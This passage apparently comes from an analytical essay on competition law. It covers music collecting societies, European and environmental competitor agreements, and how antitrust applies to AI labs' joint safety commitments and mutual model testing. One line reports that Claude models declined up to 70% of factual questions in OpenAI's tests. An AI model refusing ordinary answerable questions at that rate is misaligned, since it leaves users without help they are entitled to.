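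Stanton observed that rates rose sharply once publishers could negotiate outside the rate courts. The publishers thought this proved that the courts had been underpricing their songs, while Pandora thought it proved that a few large publishers could charge too much when nobody restrained them. The rise is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. The missing song list that Pandora complained about explains less of the rise than it first seems to, because Sony supplied lists in December 2013 and Pandora still agreed to pay more than before. However, Pandora had less than a month to find and remove the songs.

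Both rulings also came late. The appeal over ASCAP's rate ended in May 2015, when the five-year licence had less than eight months left. Stanton set BMI's rate later that month for a licence that had begun in January 2013.

### Who can license half a song?

Many songs have several writers, who may belong to different societies. Suppose an ASCAP member and a BMI member write a song together. Under "full-work" licensing, a bar with a licence from either society can play it. Under "fractional" licensing, each society licenses only its own member's share, so the bar needs licences from both.

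For decades this hardly mattered, because most large users bought licences from every major society. It became an issue after ASCAP and BMI asked the Justice Department in 2014 to loosen their decrees, because the department had to work out how partial withdrawal would affect co-written songs. The Department of Justice (2016) refused to support any changes, announced that the decrees already required full-work licences, and gave the societies a year to comply.

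The department mainly argued that a licence to half a song lacks the benefit that had made the blanket licence acceptable. The Supreme Court had praised the blanket licence in 1979 for giving users immediate access to music, which half a song can't provide. A film producer who can't clear a song can choose another, but a bar playing the radio doesn't know what will come on next and may have to turn the music off. The department also feared that owners of small shares in many songs would keep those shares out of the societies and demand high prices for them.

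BMI immediately asked Judge Stanton to rule on the question, and he held that its decree neither required full-work licences nor prohibited fractional ones. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Broadcast Music, Inc.* (2017). The court considered only the decree's text, which did not mention the issue, and both sides accepted that nobody had raised it when the decree was written in 1966 or amended in 1994. A court can't add obligations to a decree just because they would serve its purpose. If the department thought fractional licensing harmed competition, it could ask for an amendment or bring a new antitrust case.

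The Justice Department may well have been right about the economics, but it had tried to get a new rule by reinterpreting an old settlement. A decree binding AI labs would go out of date much faster than one binding collecting societies.

### The societies outside the decrees

The decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI, which had about 90% of the market in 2021. SESAC, a smaller society founded in 1930, and Global Music Rights (GMR), which the artist manager Irving Azoff started in 2013, can refuse customers or set their own prices, subject to ordinary antitrust law. Their catalogues are small but hard to avoid, and GMR's includes songs by John Lennon, Bruce Springsteen and Drake.

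Customers had to sue to restrain these societies. In *Meredith Corp. v. SESAC* (2014), a federal judge in New York let a case by local television stations go to trial. The stations had evidence that SESAC priced its alternatives to the blanket licence too high to be usable and penalised important composers for licensing their music directly. The stations that sued ASCAP thirty years earlier had lacked such evidence. SESAC settled for $58.5 million and agreed to let arbitrators decide disputes over the stations' fees until 2035. It made a similar arrangement with commercial radio in 2015, and two years later arbitrators set its radio fee at 0.2557% of revenue, about 15% of the 1.70% that ASCAP had been charging music stations.

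When the Radio Music License Committee, which negotiates for most commercial stations, sued GMR in 2016, GMR sued the committee in return, alleging that the stations were an illegal cartel of buyers. The Justice Department told the court that the per se rule also covers price fixing by buyers. The two sides settled in 2022, so no court decided whether either was breaking the law, and GMR still has no rate court.

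The lawsuits therefore gave SESAC's broadcast customers something close to a rate court, but a settlement between SESAC and television stations does not protect restaurants or hotels. Congress has also covered one small group, college radio stations outside the public network NPR. Federal Copyright Royalty Judges set what these stations pay SESAC and GMR, and in November 2026 announced a cost-of-living adjustment for 2027, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Cost-of-Living Rate Hikes Come To College Radio* (2026).

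Adding collecting societies doesn't lower prices the way adding sellers normally does, because a radio station that wants to play both Springsteen's songs and BMI's can't drop one licence when the other is a better deal. It needs every licence, so the societies compete for songwriters much more than for customers. Fractional licensing makes the problem worse, since one co-writer who moves to a new society can force every station to buy another licence for the same song.

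Members of Congress asked the Copyright Office to look into the growing number of societies. The inquiry drew over 5,000 comments, which the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) summarised in a letter that November. Television stations said that when a fourth society recruited members from the existing ones, they paid more for the same music. The hotels' trade association complained that no society lowers its fee when a rival takes some of its songs. ASCAP replied that fees had risen partly because users now paid the true market value for some of the rights, and that the catalogues were growing. The office made no new policy recommendations and treated antitrust law as largely outside its inquiry, but it repeated a warning from 2015 that treating the societies differently could reward those who avoid the decrees.

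### How Europe supervised its societies

In most European countries one society had a monopoly. The European Commission therefore began with the rule against abuse of a dominant position, now Article 102 of the EU treaty, which applies to a dominant firm even if it has made no agreement.

The Commission's first target was GEMA, the German society. In decisions of 1971 and 1972, it objected that GEMA discriminated against members from other countries and made composers hand over their rights for every use, which tied them to the society more than its work required. GEMA had to let composers divide their rights into categories, such as broadcasting and film, and take some categories elsewhere. This resembled the partial withdrawal that Cote refused to allow forty years later, but the Commission was protecting composers from their society, while the American rule protects customers from publishers.

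The next important case came from French discothèque owners, who complained that SACEM, the French society, charged them far more than societies elsewhere charged similar clubs, and would not sell them a cheaper licence for only the foreign music they mostly played. In *Ministère public v. Tournier* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that fees appreciably higher than those in other member states are a sign of abuse, provided the comparison is made on a consistent basis. A society that charges clubs 8% of their takings when its neighbours charge 3%, for example, must justify the difference. High running costs may not be a good justification, because a society without competitors has little reason to keep its costs down. The court also held that SACEM could insist on a blanket licence unless a narrower one would protect authors just as well without making it more expensive to manage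 contracts and monitor what clubs played.

A court can identify an excessive fee by comparing it with what other societies charge, without having to calculate the right fee itself, but the comparison is less useful if every society overcharges.

European societies also license each other's music, so a French club can get German songs from SACEM. In 2008 the Commission ruled against 24 societies whose contracts followed a model from CISAC, their international confederation. It prohibited clauses that stopped authors from joining a foreign society or gave each society exclusive rights in its own country. It also found that the societies had coordinated to limit every licence to one country, which forced an internet service to license its music country by country.

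In 2013, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's finding that the societies had coordinated. They had behaved alike, but the Commission had not ruled out that each society decided separately, because only a local society could catch unlicensed users. The Commission's objections to the contract clauses still stood.

The EU's 2014 directive on collective rights management covers all collecting societies. Members can choose a society in any EU country and withdraw particular categories of rights on no more than six months' notice. Societies must negotiate in good faith, charge reasonable fees on objective terms and publish annual reports. They must normally pay out money within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected it. Those that license online music across borders must be able to process the data accurately. Disputes over fees go to national courts or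 other independent bodies.

The directive covers new societies as well as existing ones, so it leaves no gap like the one SESAC and GMR occupy in America. But the freedom to withdraw rights can fragment licensing. Large publishers began taking online rights out of the national societies in the mid-2000s, after the Commission had encouraged more choice, and streaming services had to make separate deals for those catalogues. The American judges spared Pandora that problem when they rejected partial withdrawal.

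### Should supervision be permanent?

Broadcasters, streaming services, hotels and restaurants want to keep the American decrees because the decrees guarantee immediate access, equal treatment and a way to challenge the fee. The Department of Justice accepted much of this in 2016, finding that the industry had developed in reliance on the decrees. It also thought legislation might be better.

ASCAP and BMI want a freer market. In 2019 ASCAP proposed ending the decrees after a transition period, noting that the department's own policy was to limit decrees to ten years. Sony and Universal told Cote that they doubted a rate court could find the market price. Some of the terms also make little sense now. For example, ASCAP may license only the right to perform a song, although streaming services also need the right to reproduce it.

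Makan Delrahim, the head of the department's antitrust division, largely agreed with them. In *Statement of the Department of Justice* (2021), he wrote that permanent decrees were "not the answer" and that a third party who sets prices may not share the owner's goals. But after a two-year review and more than 800 public submissions, he left both decrees unchanged and recommended reviewing them every five years. Matthews and O'Neill, who ran ASCAP and BMI, expressed their organizations' disappointment in *An Open Letter* (2021). Songwriters were divided, however, and the Nashville Songwriters Association International (NSAI, 2021) had asked for no immediate changes so that a recent reform could take effect first.

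That reform, the Music Modernization Act of 2018, addressed some of the complaints. A judge who supervises a decree no longer sets fees under it, and the court may now, in more cases, consider what streaming services pay for recordings. The department must also notify Congress before it tries to end either decree. The next review was due in January 2026 on Delrahim's timetable, but the department does not appear to have started one. Both decrees remain in force. ASCAP's was last amended in 2001 and BMI's in 1994.

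The critics are right that the process is slow and that judges are not especially good at pricing music, as the two Pandora rulings showed. The delay does less damage because customers can use the music while they argue about the fee. Ending the decrees would not necessarily leave prices to the market. SESAC never had a decree, but after years of litigation, arbitrators ended up setting fees for its largest customers, while its smaller customers had nobody to appeal to.

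## 1999–2026: agreements between competitors to protect the environment

Since the 1990s, competition authorities have also judged agreements in which rivals stop selling a product because it wastes energy, pollutes or makes animals suffer. A joint pause in AI development would be more like these agreements than like a blanket licence.

### Washing machines

European washing machines carried an energy label with seven classes, from A (the most efficient) to G. In September 1997, manufacturers with about 90% of the market agreed through CECED, their trade association, to stop making or importing most machines in classes E to G after 1997 and most in class D after 1999. Each company reported its sales to an independent consultant, who passed on only the totals.

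The European Commission, in its *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), found that this was a restriction by object. Some companies had been making only efficient machines, and the agreement assured them that nobody would undercut them with cheaper, less efficient ones. It would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995, although machines in classes D to G made up only 10–11% of sales by 1997. The Commission nevertheless exempted the agreement until the end of 2001, under the four conditions that are now in Article 101(3). (The official text gives the year of the decision as 1999, but CECED dates it to January 2000.)

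The agreement was a good deal for buyers. Bringing a machine up to class C would add about €6 to €60 to the cost of making it, and the buyer would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months. Since a machine lasted about 12 years, the savings would repay the extra cost 3.6 to 16 times over.

The Commission also counted the benefits of cleaner air, valuing each tonne of carbon dioxide at €41–61. The 3.5 million tonnes that CECED expected to save by 2010 would therefore be worth roughly €144–214 million. Including other pollutants, the Commission estimated the benefits to society at more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. It added that these benefits would give consumers a fair share even if individual buyers saved nothing. AI labs would want to rely on that statement, because a pause would probably offer their subscribers little beyond the benefits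 to society as a whole.

The Commission considered milder options to decide whether the ban was indispensable. Under a target for the industry's average efficiency, large retailers might have kept ordering the cheap machines. The manufacturers could have relied on information campaigns, but buyers already had the energy label and still ignored the pollution they caused. Competition also continued under the agreement, because the manufacturers could reach the minimum by any technical means and still competed on price, brand and features. Companies outside the agreement could go on selling inefficient machines.

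The European Commission (2001) later examined and approved similar agreements on dishwashers and electric water heaters.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In 2013 Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors agreed on a minimum standard for chicken, which they called the Chicken of Tomorrow. The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21, and farms would emit less ammonia and dust. The supermarkets, which sold 95% of the country's chicken meat, would stop selling anything below the standard.

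The Dutch competition authority, ACM, had its economists work out whether shoppers would gain. In *Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'*, Mulder, Zomer and colleagues (2014) put the extra cost at €1.46 per kilo of chicken breast and assumed that shoppers would pay all of it. To estimate the benefits, they asked people in 1,603 households to choose repeatedly between two kinds of chicken, or neither. The chickens differed in price and in how they had been kept, so the answers showed how much people would pay for each improvement.

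On average, respondents would pay 11.2 cents more per 500 grams for each fewer bird per square metre, and 2.3 cents more for each extra day of life. The plan offered two fewer birds and five extra days, so it was worth 2 × 11.2 + 5 × 2.3 = 34 cents per 500 grams, or 68 cents a kilo. The economists added 14 cents for cleaner air, using standard estimates of the cost of pollution. The total of 82 cents was a little over half of what the plan would cost shoppers.

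The problem was partly that the plan did little for the chickens. Animal welfare experts expected a slight improvement at best. Respondents would have paid €2.20 more per 500 grams for birds that could go outside, and €3.17 for certainty that the birds were fully stunned before slaughter, but the plan included neither.

In January 2015 ACM announced that the plan restricted competition and did not qualify for an exemption. ACM's chairman, Chris Fonteijn, said in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* that he did not think supermarkets needed a joint arrangement to take regular chicken off the shelves. They were already selling better chicken to customers who wanted it.

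A blog post on the decision, Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?*, objected that this evidence came from a niche. A supermarket risks very little by adding organic chicken, but if it drops its cheapest chicken, it may lose customers to rivals that keep theirs. The survey gives this argument some support, because respondents would pay 75 cents more per 500 grams for a type of chicken that many other people also bought. This suggests that they did not want to make a sacrifice that changed nothing. The economists did not count the 75 cents as a benefit of the plan, because most people already bought the same regular chicken.

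Five years later, the supermarkets had raised their standards without an agreement. ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* reports that virtually all the chicken on sale in 2020 exceeded the plan's standards, and that the market share of chicken with an independent welfare label almost doubled between 2014 and 2018. ACM was judging its own decision, and nobody can know how quickly the plan would have worked. Still, the result suggests that companies in a competitive market can sometimes raise standards on their own. AI labs that said they could test more carefully only if their rivals did too would have to explain why some labs already test more than others.

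### German carmakers and the size of a tank

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. Injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust can remove most of them. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but the driver then has to refill the tank more often, or the car needs a larger tank, which adds weight and takes up space.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about these systems. According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the official summary of its decision, they agreed in June 2009 to use small tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 km. They assumed a car would use 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 km, which meant tanks of 8 to 10 litres. A car that used 1.5 litres per 1,000 km to make its exhaust cleaner would have emptied a 10-litre tank after about 6,700 km. The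 companies also signalled to each other that they would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required.

The carmakers never carried out the agreement on tanks. They fitted much larger ones, and in October 2014 they accepted that they could not agree on a uniform size. The Commission still found a restriction by object. Article 101 expressly mentions agreements that limit "technical development", and the companies had removed uncertainty about whether a rival would offer a cleaner car.

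The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million, about €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission cut all the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, without any agreement on prices, customers or markets. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge, said the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong", according to EACCNY's *Antitrust*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement.

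Because the case was new, the Commission's competition department also told the companies which parts of their cooperation it would not pursue. Its letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), lists eight:

- developing a common software platform for dosing AdBlue, which each company then configured for its own cars;
- concentrating their joint research on liquid systems, since each company could still develop other technologies;
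- standardising the filler neck, so that any bottle or pump would fit;
- writing joint specifications for parts, as minimum requirements that each company could exceed;
- discussing quality standards for AdBlue;
- discussing how a car should warn its driver to refill;
- planning a refilling network, using anonymous and aggregated data on demand;
- preparing a common position on future emissions laws, provided they did not use it to coordinate what they sold.

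Under the letter and the fines, rivals can build common tools and set minimum requirements, but they can't assure each other that nobody will do better. For AI labs, the letter would support a shared testing platform or a common format for reporting dangerous capabilities. The decision itself is a serious obstacle to a pause because, although the labs would want to limit capabilities rather than safety, new capabilities are also technical development that customers pay for.

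In April 2025, the EU fined carmakers €458 million for limiting competition over recycling (Hodgson, 2025, *EU fines carmakers €458 million for anti-recycling cartel*). Britain's competition authority fined carmakers a further £77.7 million in a parallel case (CMA, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*). Among other things, the companies had agreed to limit how they advertised the recyclability of their cars. AI labs should therefore be careful about agreeing not to criticise each other's safety records.

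### What the 2023 guidelines allow

The Commission's first guidelines on cooperation between competitors, from 2001, had a chapter on environmental agreements, but the Commission dropped it from the 2010 version (Little, Berg and colleagues, 2023, *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*). The version that took effect in July 2023 has a chapter on sustainability. The Commission uses the term broadly enough to include human rights and animal welfare, but the chapter does not mention AI safety.

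The most useful part for companies is a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, lists six conditions, all of which an agreement must meet:

- The process of writing the standard is transparent.
- Nobody has to take part.
- Participants can adopt higher standards.
- They do not exchange commercially sensitive information.
- The standard applies without discrimination, and someone monitors compliance.
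- Either the agreement does not raise prices significantly, or the participants have no more than 20% of the affected market.

A standard can qualify even if it binds the companies that sign it. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) calls this a step change. Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines* says companies may also agree to phase out unsustainable products, as the washing-machine makers did.

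The Commission kept its strict view of agreements like the German carmakers'. Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines* explains that competitors restrict competition by object if they agree to pass a standard's costs on to customers, or to develop technology only as far as the law requires. If the parties can show that their agreement's main aim is sustainability, and this casts reasonable doubt on whether it is harmful by nature, the authority must examine its actual effects. Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission cautiously confirmed its traditional approach while accepting a wider range of benefits.

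An agreement outside the safe harbour may still need an exemption, and the new guidelines are stricter than the washing-machine decision about whose benefits can justify one. The Commission now counts benefits to society only if the people who receive them largely overlap with the customers the agreement harms, and then it counts only those customers' share. Cleaner fuel can pass this test because the drivers who buy it also breathe the cleaner air.

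Suppose a pause were worth €20 in added safety to each of 450 million people in the EU, and cost 100 million AI subscribers €50 each. Society would gain €9 billion and lose €5 billion. But the subscribers' own share of the benefit would be only €2 billion, less than their €5 billion cost, so the pause would fail. It might well have passed under the reasoning in the washing-machine case. To pass now, the subscribers would need to value the safety at more than €50 each, and the labs would have to prove it, perhaps with a survey like the Dutch one. People would probably find AI safety even harder to price than two fewer chickens per square metre.

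### The Super League and defences outside Article 101(3)

European companies once had some hope of avoiding this calculation. In *Wouters* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld a Dutch rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the court thought the bar association could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the court applied the same approach to anti-doping rules in swimming. A rule of this kind did not breach Article 101 if it pursued a legitimate public aim and went no further than necessary, so nobody had to prove that customers gained.

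The court narrowed this defence in *European Superleague Company* (December 2023). Twelve football clubs had announced a breakaway competition in 2021, and the governing bodies FIFA and UEFA threatened the clubs and their players with bans. FIFA's and UEFA's rules required their approval for any new competition but set no clear and objective criteria for granting it. The court held that such rules restrict competition by object, and that a party defending a restriction by object cannot use the *Wouters* defence and can rely only on Article 101(3).

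The ruling does not necessarily undermine the 2023 guidelines, because a sustainability aim may still help to show that an agreement is not a restriction by object. But if an authority finds that it is one, a good aim is not enough to justify it. A pause would probably be a restriction by object, since the labs would be agreeing to limit development. A professional rule about testing, adopted by a body with clear criteria, would have a better chance of being allowed.

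### California's agreements with car and truck makers

American law has no equivalent of Article 101(3), and no American court has reviewed an agreement like CECED's. The closest recent disputes concern agreements that a state government negotiated.

In July 2019, when the Trump administration was planning to weaken federal emission standards for cars, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California's air regulator to reduce emissions from their new cars nationwide by 3.7% a year. This was less than existing federal rules required but more than the administration wanted. In August, the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into whether the companies had agreed only with California or also with one another.

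A company can promise a regulator almost anything on its own, but if each company signs only because it knows that its rivals will, the regulator can become a go-between for an agreement among them. Delrahim, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, argued that a worthy aim does not excuse collusion. Critics thought the inquiry was political. John Elias, a lawyer at the department, told Congress in 2020 that its leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case, and the companies later signed separate contracts with California.

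Truck makers fared worse. In July 2023, the main American manufacturers and their trade association signed the Clean Truck Partnership with the same regulator. California relaxed some of its rules on nitrogen oxides and promised more notice of future ones. In return, the companies promised to meet the state's requirements for selling zero-emission trucks, even if a court ruled that California had no authority to impose them.

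That promise worried the FTC. The government can require companies to sell fewer diesel trucks, but if the requirement ends and rivals have promised each other to keep following it, they may have agreed to restrict output. In August 2025 the FTC closed its investigation without having to prove that anyone had broken the law, after four heavy-truck makers (Daimler, International, Paccar and Volvo) and the trade association committed not to enforce the partnership or make similar deals.

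Neither investigation produced a ruling, so they are weak evidence of what the law requires. But they show that a company can follow a regulator's wishes and still face an antitrust investigation from another part of the government. Labs that signed identical commitments with California would face less antitrust risk if each negotiated separately, could withdraw independently and made no promise that depended on its rivals.

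### *Texas v. BlackRock*

In November 2024, eleven states, later joined by two more, sued the investment managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in Texas over an alleged agreement that grew out of public climate pledges. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024), the states alleged that the three had used their large shareholdings in coal companies to make those companies produce less coal. The Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement of interest in the case, which is still pending.

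On 1 August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025) reported. Although there was no signed agreement to cut coal output, he thought the states had alleged enough circumstantial evidence of an agreement. The investors had joined the same climate initiatives at around the same time, made similar public commitments and voted against coal company directors. He also thought their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" suggested an agreement. The states had plausibly claimed that output fell and prices rose in some coal markets between 2019 and 2022.

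These are still only allegations, and the investors may have had other reasons for what they did. Many of their clients cared about the climate, and each firm could have decided on its own that coal was a bad long-term investment. But the ruling should worry AI labs. They too have signed joint statements about a shared danger, and their executives often describe slowing down as a moral duty. If several labs delayed their models soon after such a statement, a plaintiff could quote it as evidence that they had agreed to the delays.

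Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $29.5 million and promised that for five years it would neither press companies to cut their carbon emissions nor join any organisation that advocates specific output or emissions targets. BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the case. In March they asked the judge to dismiss part of it, arguing that electricity buyers were too far removed from the coal market to support a claim, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states opposed the request in April, when a verdict was still far off.

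### Why some agreements survived, and how much government support helped

The washing-machine agreement is the only one of these that an authority examined in full, found restrictive and still approved. It differed from the Dutch chicken plan mainly in that buyers recouped the extra they paid. The manufacturers could also explain why none of them could easily act alone. They had set a minimum that anyone could exceed, unlike the German carmakers, who had reassured each other that nobody would go beyond the minimum.

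Labs could probably design a testing standard that has all these advantages. It would be harder to design a pause that has any of them, because subscribers would wait longer for better models without getting money back, any lab can delay a model by itself, and a limit on capabilities is a maximum.

Government support made less difference than companies might expect. The European Union wanted more efficient appliances, but the washing-machine makers still had to prove all four conditions. The FTC objected to the truck agreement even though California had negotiated it. Federal encouragement had not protected the American carmakers from the smog suit of 1969 either.

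In 2013 the Dutch government, employers, unions and environmental groups negotiated a national energy agreement, under which power companies would close five coal plants built in the 1980s. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, objected that customers would lose more through higher electricity prices than they would gain from cleaner air. It did not count lower carbon dioxide emissions as a benefit, because Europe's emissions trading system capped the total and other companies could use the permits that the plants no longer needed. An agreement between AI labs to pause development could face a similar objection if labs outside it caught up. The Dutch government instead got the plants closed by setting legal efficiency standards that they could not meet.

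## 2019–2026: joint safety commitments and testing among AI labs

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing prose, but held back the full version until November because it feared people would use it for spam and disinformation. The delay could help only if no other lab was about to publish a similar model, and OpenAI had trouble finding out whether any was. In its report on the episode, which Hua and Belfield quote, the company said it was "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". It recommended that labs set up channels for discussing unpublished work. This would mean competitors telling each other what they were about to release, which could raise antitrust concerns.

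The same year, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made an early case for cooperation between labs in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. In April 2020, Brundage and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which listed ways for labs to prove claims about their systems, such as outside audits and shared records of accidents. In a short appendix, they warned that cooperation between competing labs could raise antitrust problems even if its purpose was good.

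### Fourteen proposals under European law

Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, then analyzed fourteen such proposals under Article 101. They began with the "Assist Clause", the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a leading rival and help it.

If several labs agreed to adopt such clauses, they could break the law immediately, even if nothing ever triggered the promise. Separate promises could also be a problem, because if labs announced them one after another, the European Commission might treat the announcements as a way of reaching an understanding. In 2016 it took that preliminary view of shipping lines that had publicly announced price rises. Hua and Belfield therefore advised OpenAI not to ask its competitors to follow its example.

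Carrying out the promise would raise a separate problem, because a leading lab and its helper would probably be too big for the EU's automatic exemption for joint research. That exemption never covers partners who limit output, and for existing technologies it covers only partners with no more than 25% of the market between them. Without it, they would have to prove that they met the four conditions of Article 101(3), starting with evidence that racing makes AI less safe, although the usual assumption in competition law is that racing gives customers better products. They would also face what the two researchers call a catch-22: the arrangement is more likely to be lawful if more labs stay outside it, but then it does less to slow the race.

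Hua and Belfield suggested that labs cooperate as early as possible, leave some serious competitors out of the arrangement, and move the assisting lab's staff to safety research instead of dismissing them. This is sensible legal advice, but it doesn't suit OpenAI's clause very well, because the clause's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and the law is most suspicious of cooperation between companies that are both near a launch.

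They were less worried about the Windfall Clause, under which a lab promises to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, such as $1 trillion. The risk is that labs sign only after assuring each other that they all will, and then limit sales to avoid paying. Whether they would do so depends on how the payment is calculated. Suppose a lab makes $1.01 trillion in profit. If it owes 20% of the amount above the threshold, it pays $2 billion and keeps $1.008 trillion, so it still gains by passing the threshold. If it owes 20% of its entire profit once it passes the threshold, it keeps only $808 billion and would have kept more by earning just under $1 trillion.

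Their other proposals were closer to what labs went on to do:

| Proposal | Main legal risk | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Labs inspect each other's systems | The inspector learns a rival's research plans | Have an independent body do it |
| A lab gives rivals a "heads-up" before a release | It reveals future plans, and the rivals may agree on a delay | Send the material to a standards body with written criteria |
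| Labs lend each other staff | Staff pass on more than the joint project needs | Restrict them by contract and keep them away from commercial teams |
| Outside auditors check every lab | The auditor passes secrets between labs, or refuses to audit some of them | Make the auditor independent and open to all |
| Labs pay people who find flaws | A competitor that reports a flaw reveals its own methods | Share only what the report requires |
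| Labs adopt common tests | The tests shut out some developers or technologies | Keep them voluntary, with an open process and fair access |
| Labs adopt norms on publishing research | The norms require them to withhold it | Keep the norms as guidance |

The heads-up, roughly what OpenAI had wanted in 2019, worried them more than the other exchanges of information. If it led labs to agree on a delay, it could be a restriction by object.

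Hua and Belfield used the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include many of the largest technology companies, as their example of common tests. Its standards were voluntary and public. But because its members were so large, even a voluntary standard would probably spread through the industry, so the process for writing it had to be fair. They found that process hard to follow because the organisation had no formal vote and did not make clear how it used public comments. American courts have looked for similar safeguards in the standards of older industries.

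### What labs promised, and to whom

AI companies made their first big set of promises to the US government. Fifteen American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Among other things, the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They did not say what test result would stop a release, so the commitments limited output only in that testing takes time.

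Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments. The four competitors said they would work together on safety research and best practices, but they did not promise to withhold anything. The Forum admits companies that build frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, and the second requirement leaves room for judgement. Hua and Belfield had warned that if companies need to belong to a group in order to compete, its membership rules should be objective and apply equally to all. Companies do not yet need to belong to the Forum to compete, but they could if big customers started to ask for membership.

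At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Each company would decide what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

Sixteen companies, many of them rivals, promised on the same day to limit output under some conditions. Their best defense against an antitrust claim is that they made the promise to governments and that each set its own threshold, so one lab can release a model that another would have withheld under its own policy. They were also slow to follow through, since METR counted only twelve published policies. This is disappointing for safety, but it makes a hidden agreement less plausible, because companies relying on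 each other's restraint would probably have complained about the missing policies.

A plaintiff could still cite the Seoul summit as evidence of an agreement, as the states cited climate pledges in *Texas v. BlackRock*. If several companies that signed the Seoul commitments held back models at about the same time, each would want records showing that it had applied its own policy to its own test results.

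### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some safeguards so that the other could complete its tests, and both published their results in August.

A court would probably find little to object to in this arrangement. The two labs had to agree on access, but all the models were already on sale, and neither lab promised to change or withdraw anything. The tests also gave customers a comparison they could not easily have made themselves. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, for example, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and made more mistakes.

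Tests of unreleased models would be more useful for safety, because a lab could fix problems before release. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that the labs "potentially" tested only public models because they feared regulatory scrutiny, but he cites no statement from either company giving that reason.

There is some indirect evidence for his suggestion. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards", although that remark is about standards rather than this exercise. The Justice Department and the FTC had acknowledged, in their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, that companies might avoid useful cooperation if they thought the law was hostile to it. The agencies withdrew those guidelines a few months before the tests. A lab that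 examines a rival's next model also learns what the rival is about to sell, which would give its lawyers a specific reason for concern.

But a lab has good reasons to keep an unreleased model from its closest competitor even if the law allows sharing. Hua and Belfield expected companies to guard such information to protect their intellectual property. Labs can also have an unreleased model tested without involving a rival. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. In 2026, the White House and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed a framework for government review of models before launch (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). Antitrust law did not stop the Frontier Model Forum's members from arranging in March 2025 to share safety information.

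Fear of antitrust law probably makes AI labs less likely to test unreleased models together, but no public evidence shows that it was the main obstacle in 2025. If the Justice Department approved a specific plan for joint tests and the labs still declined to run them, commercial secrecy would be the better explanation.

### The 2026 White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Reports from December list SpaceX in place of xAI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord is one page long and provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies also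 agreed to protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments each company made then. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

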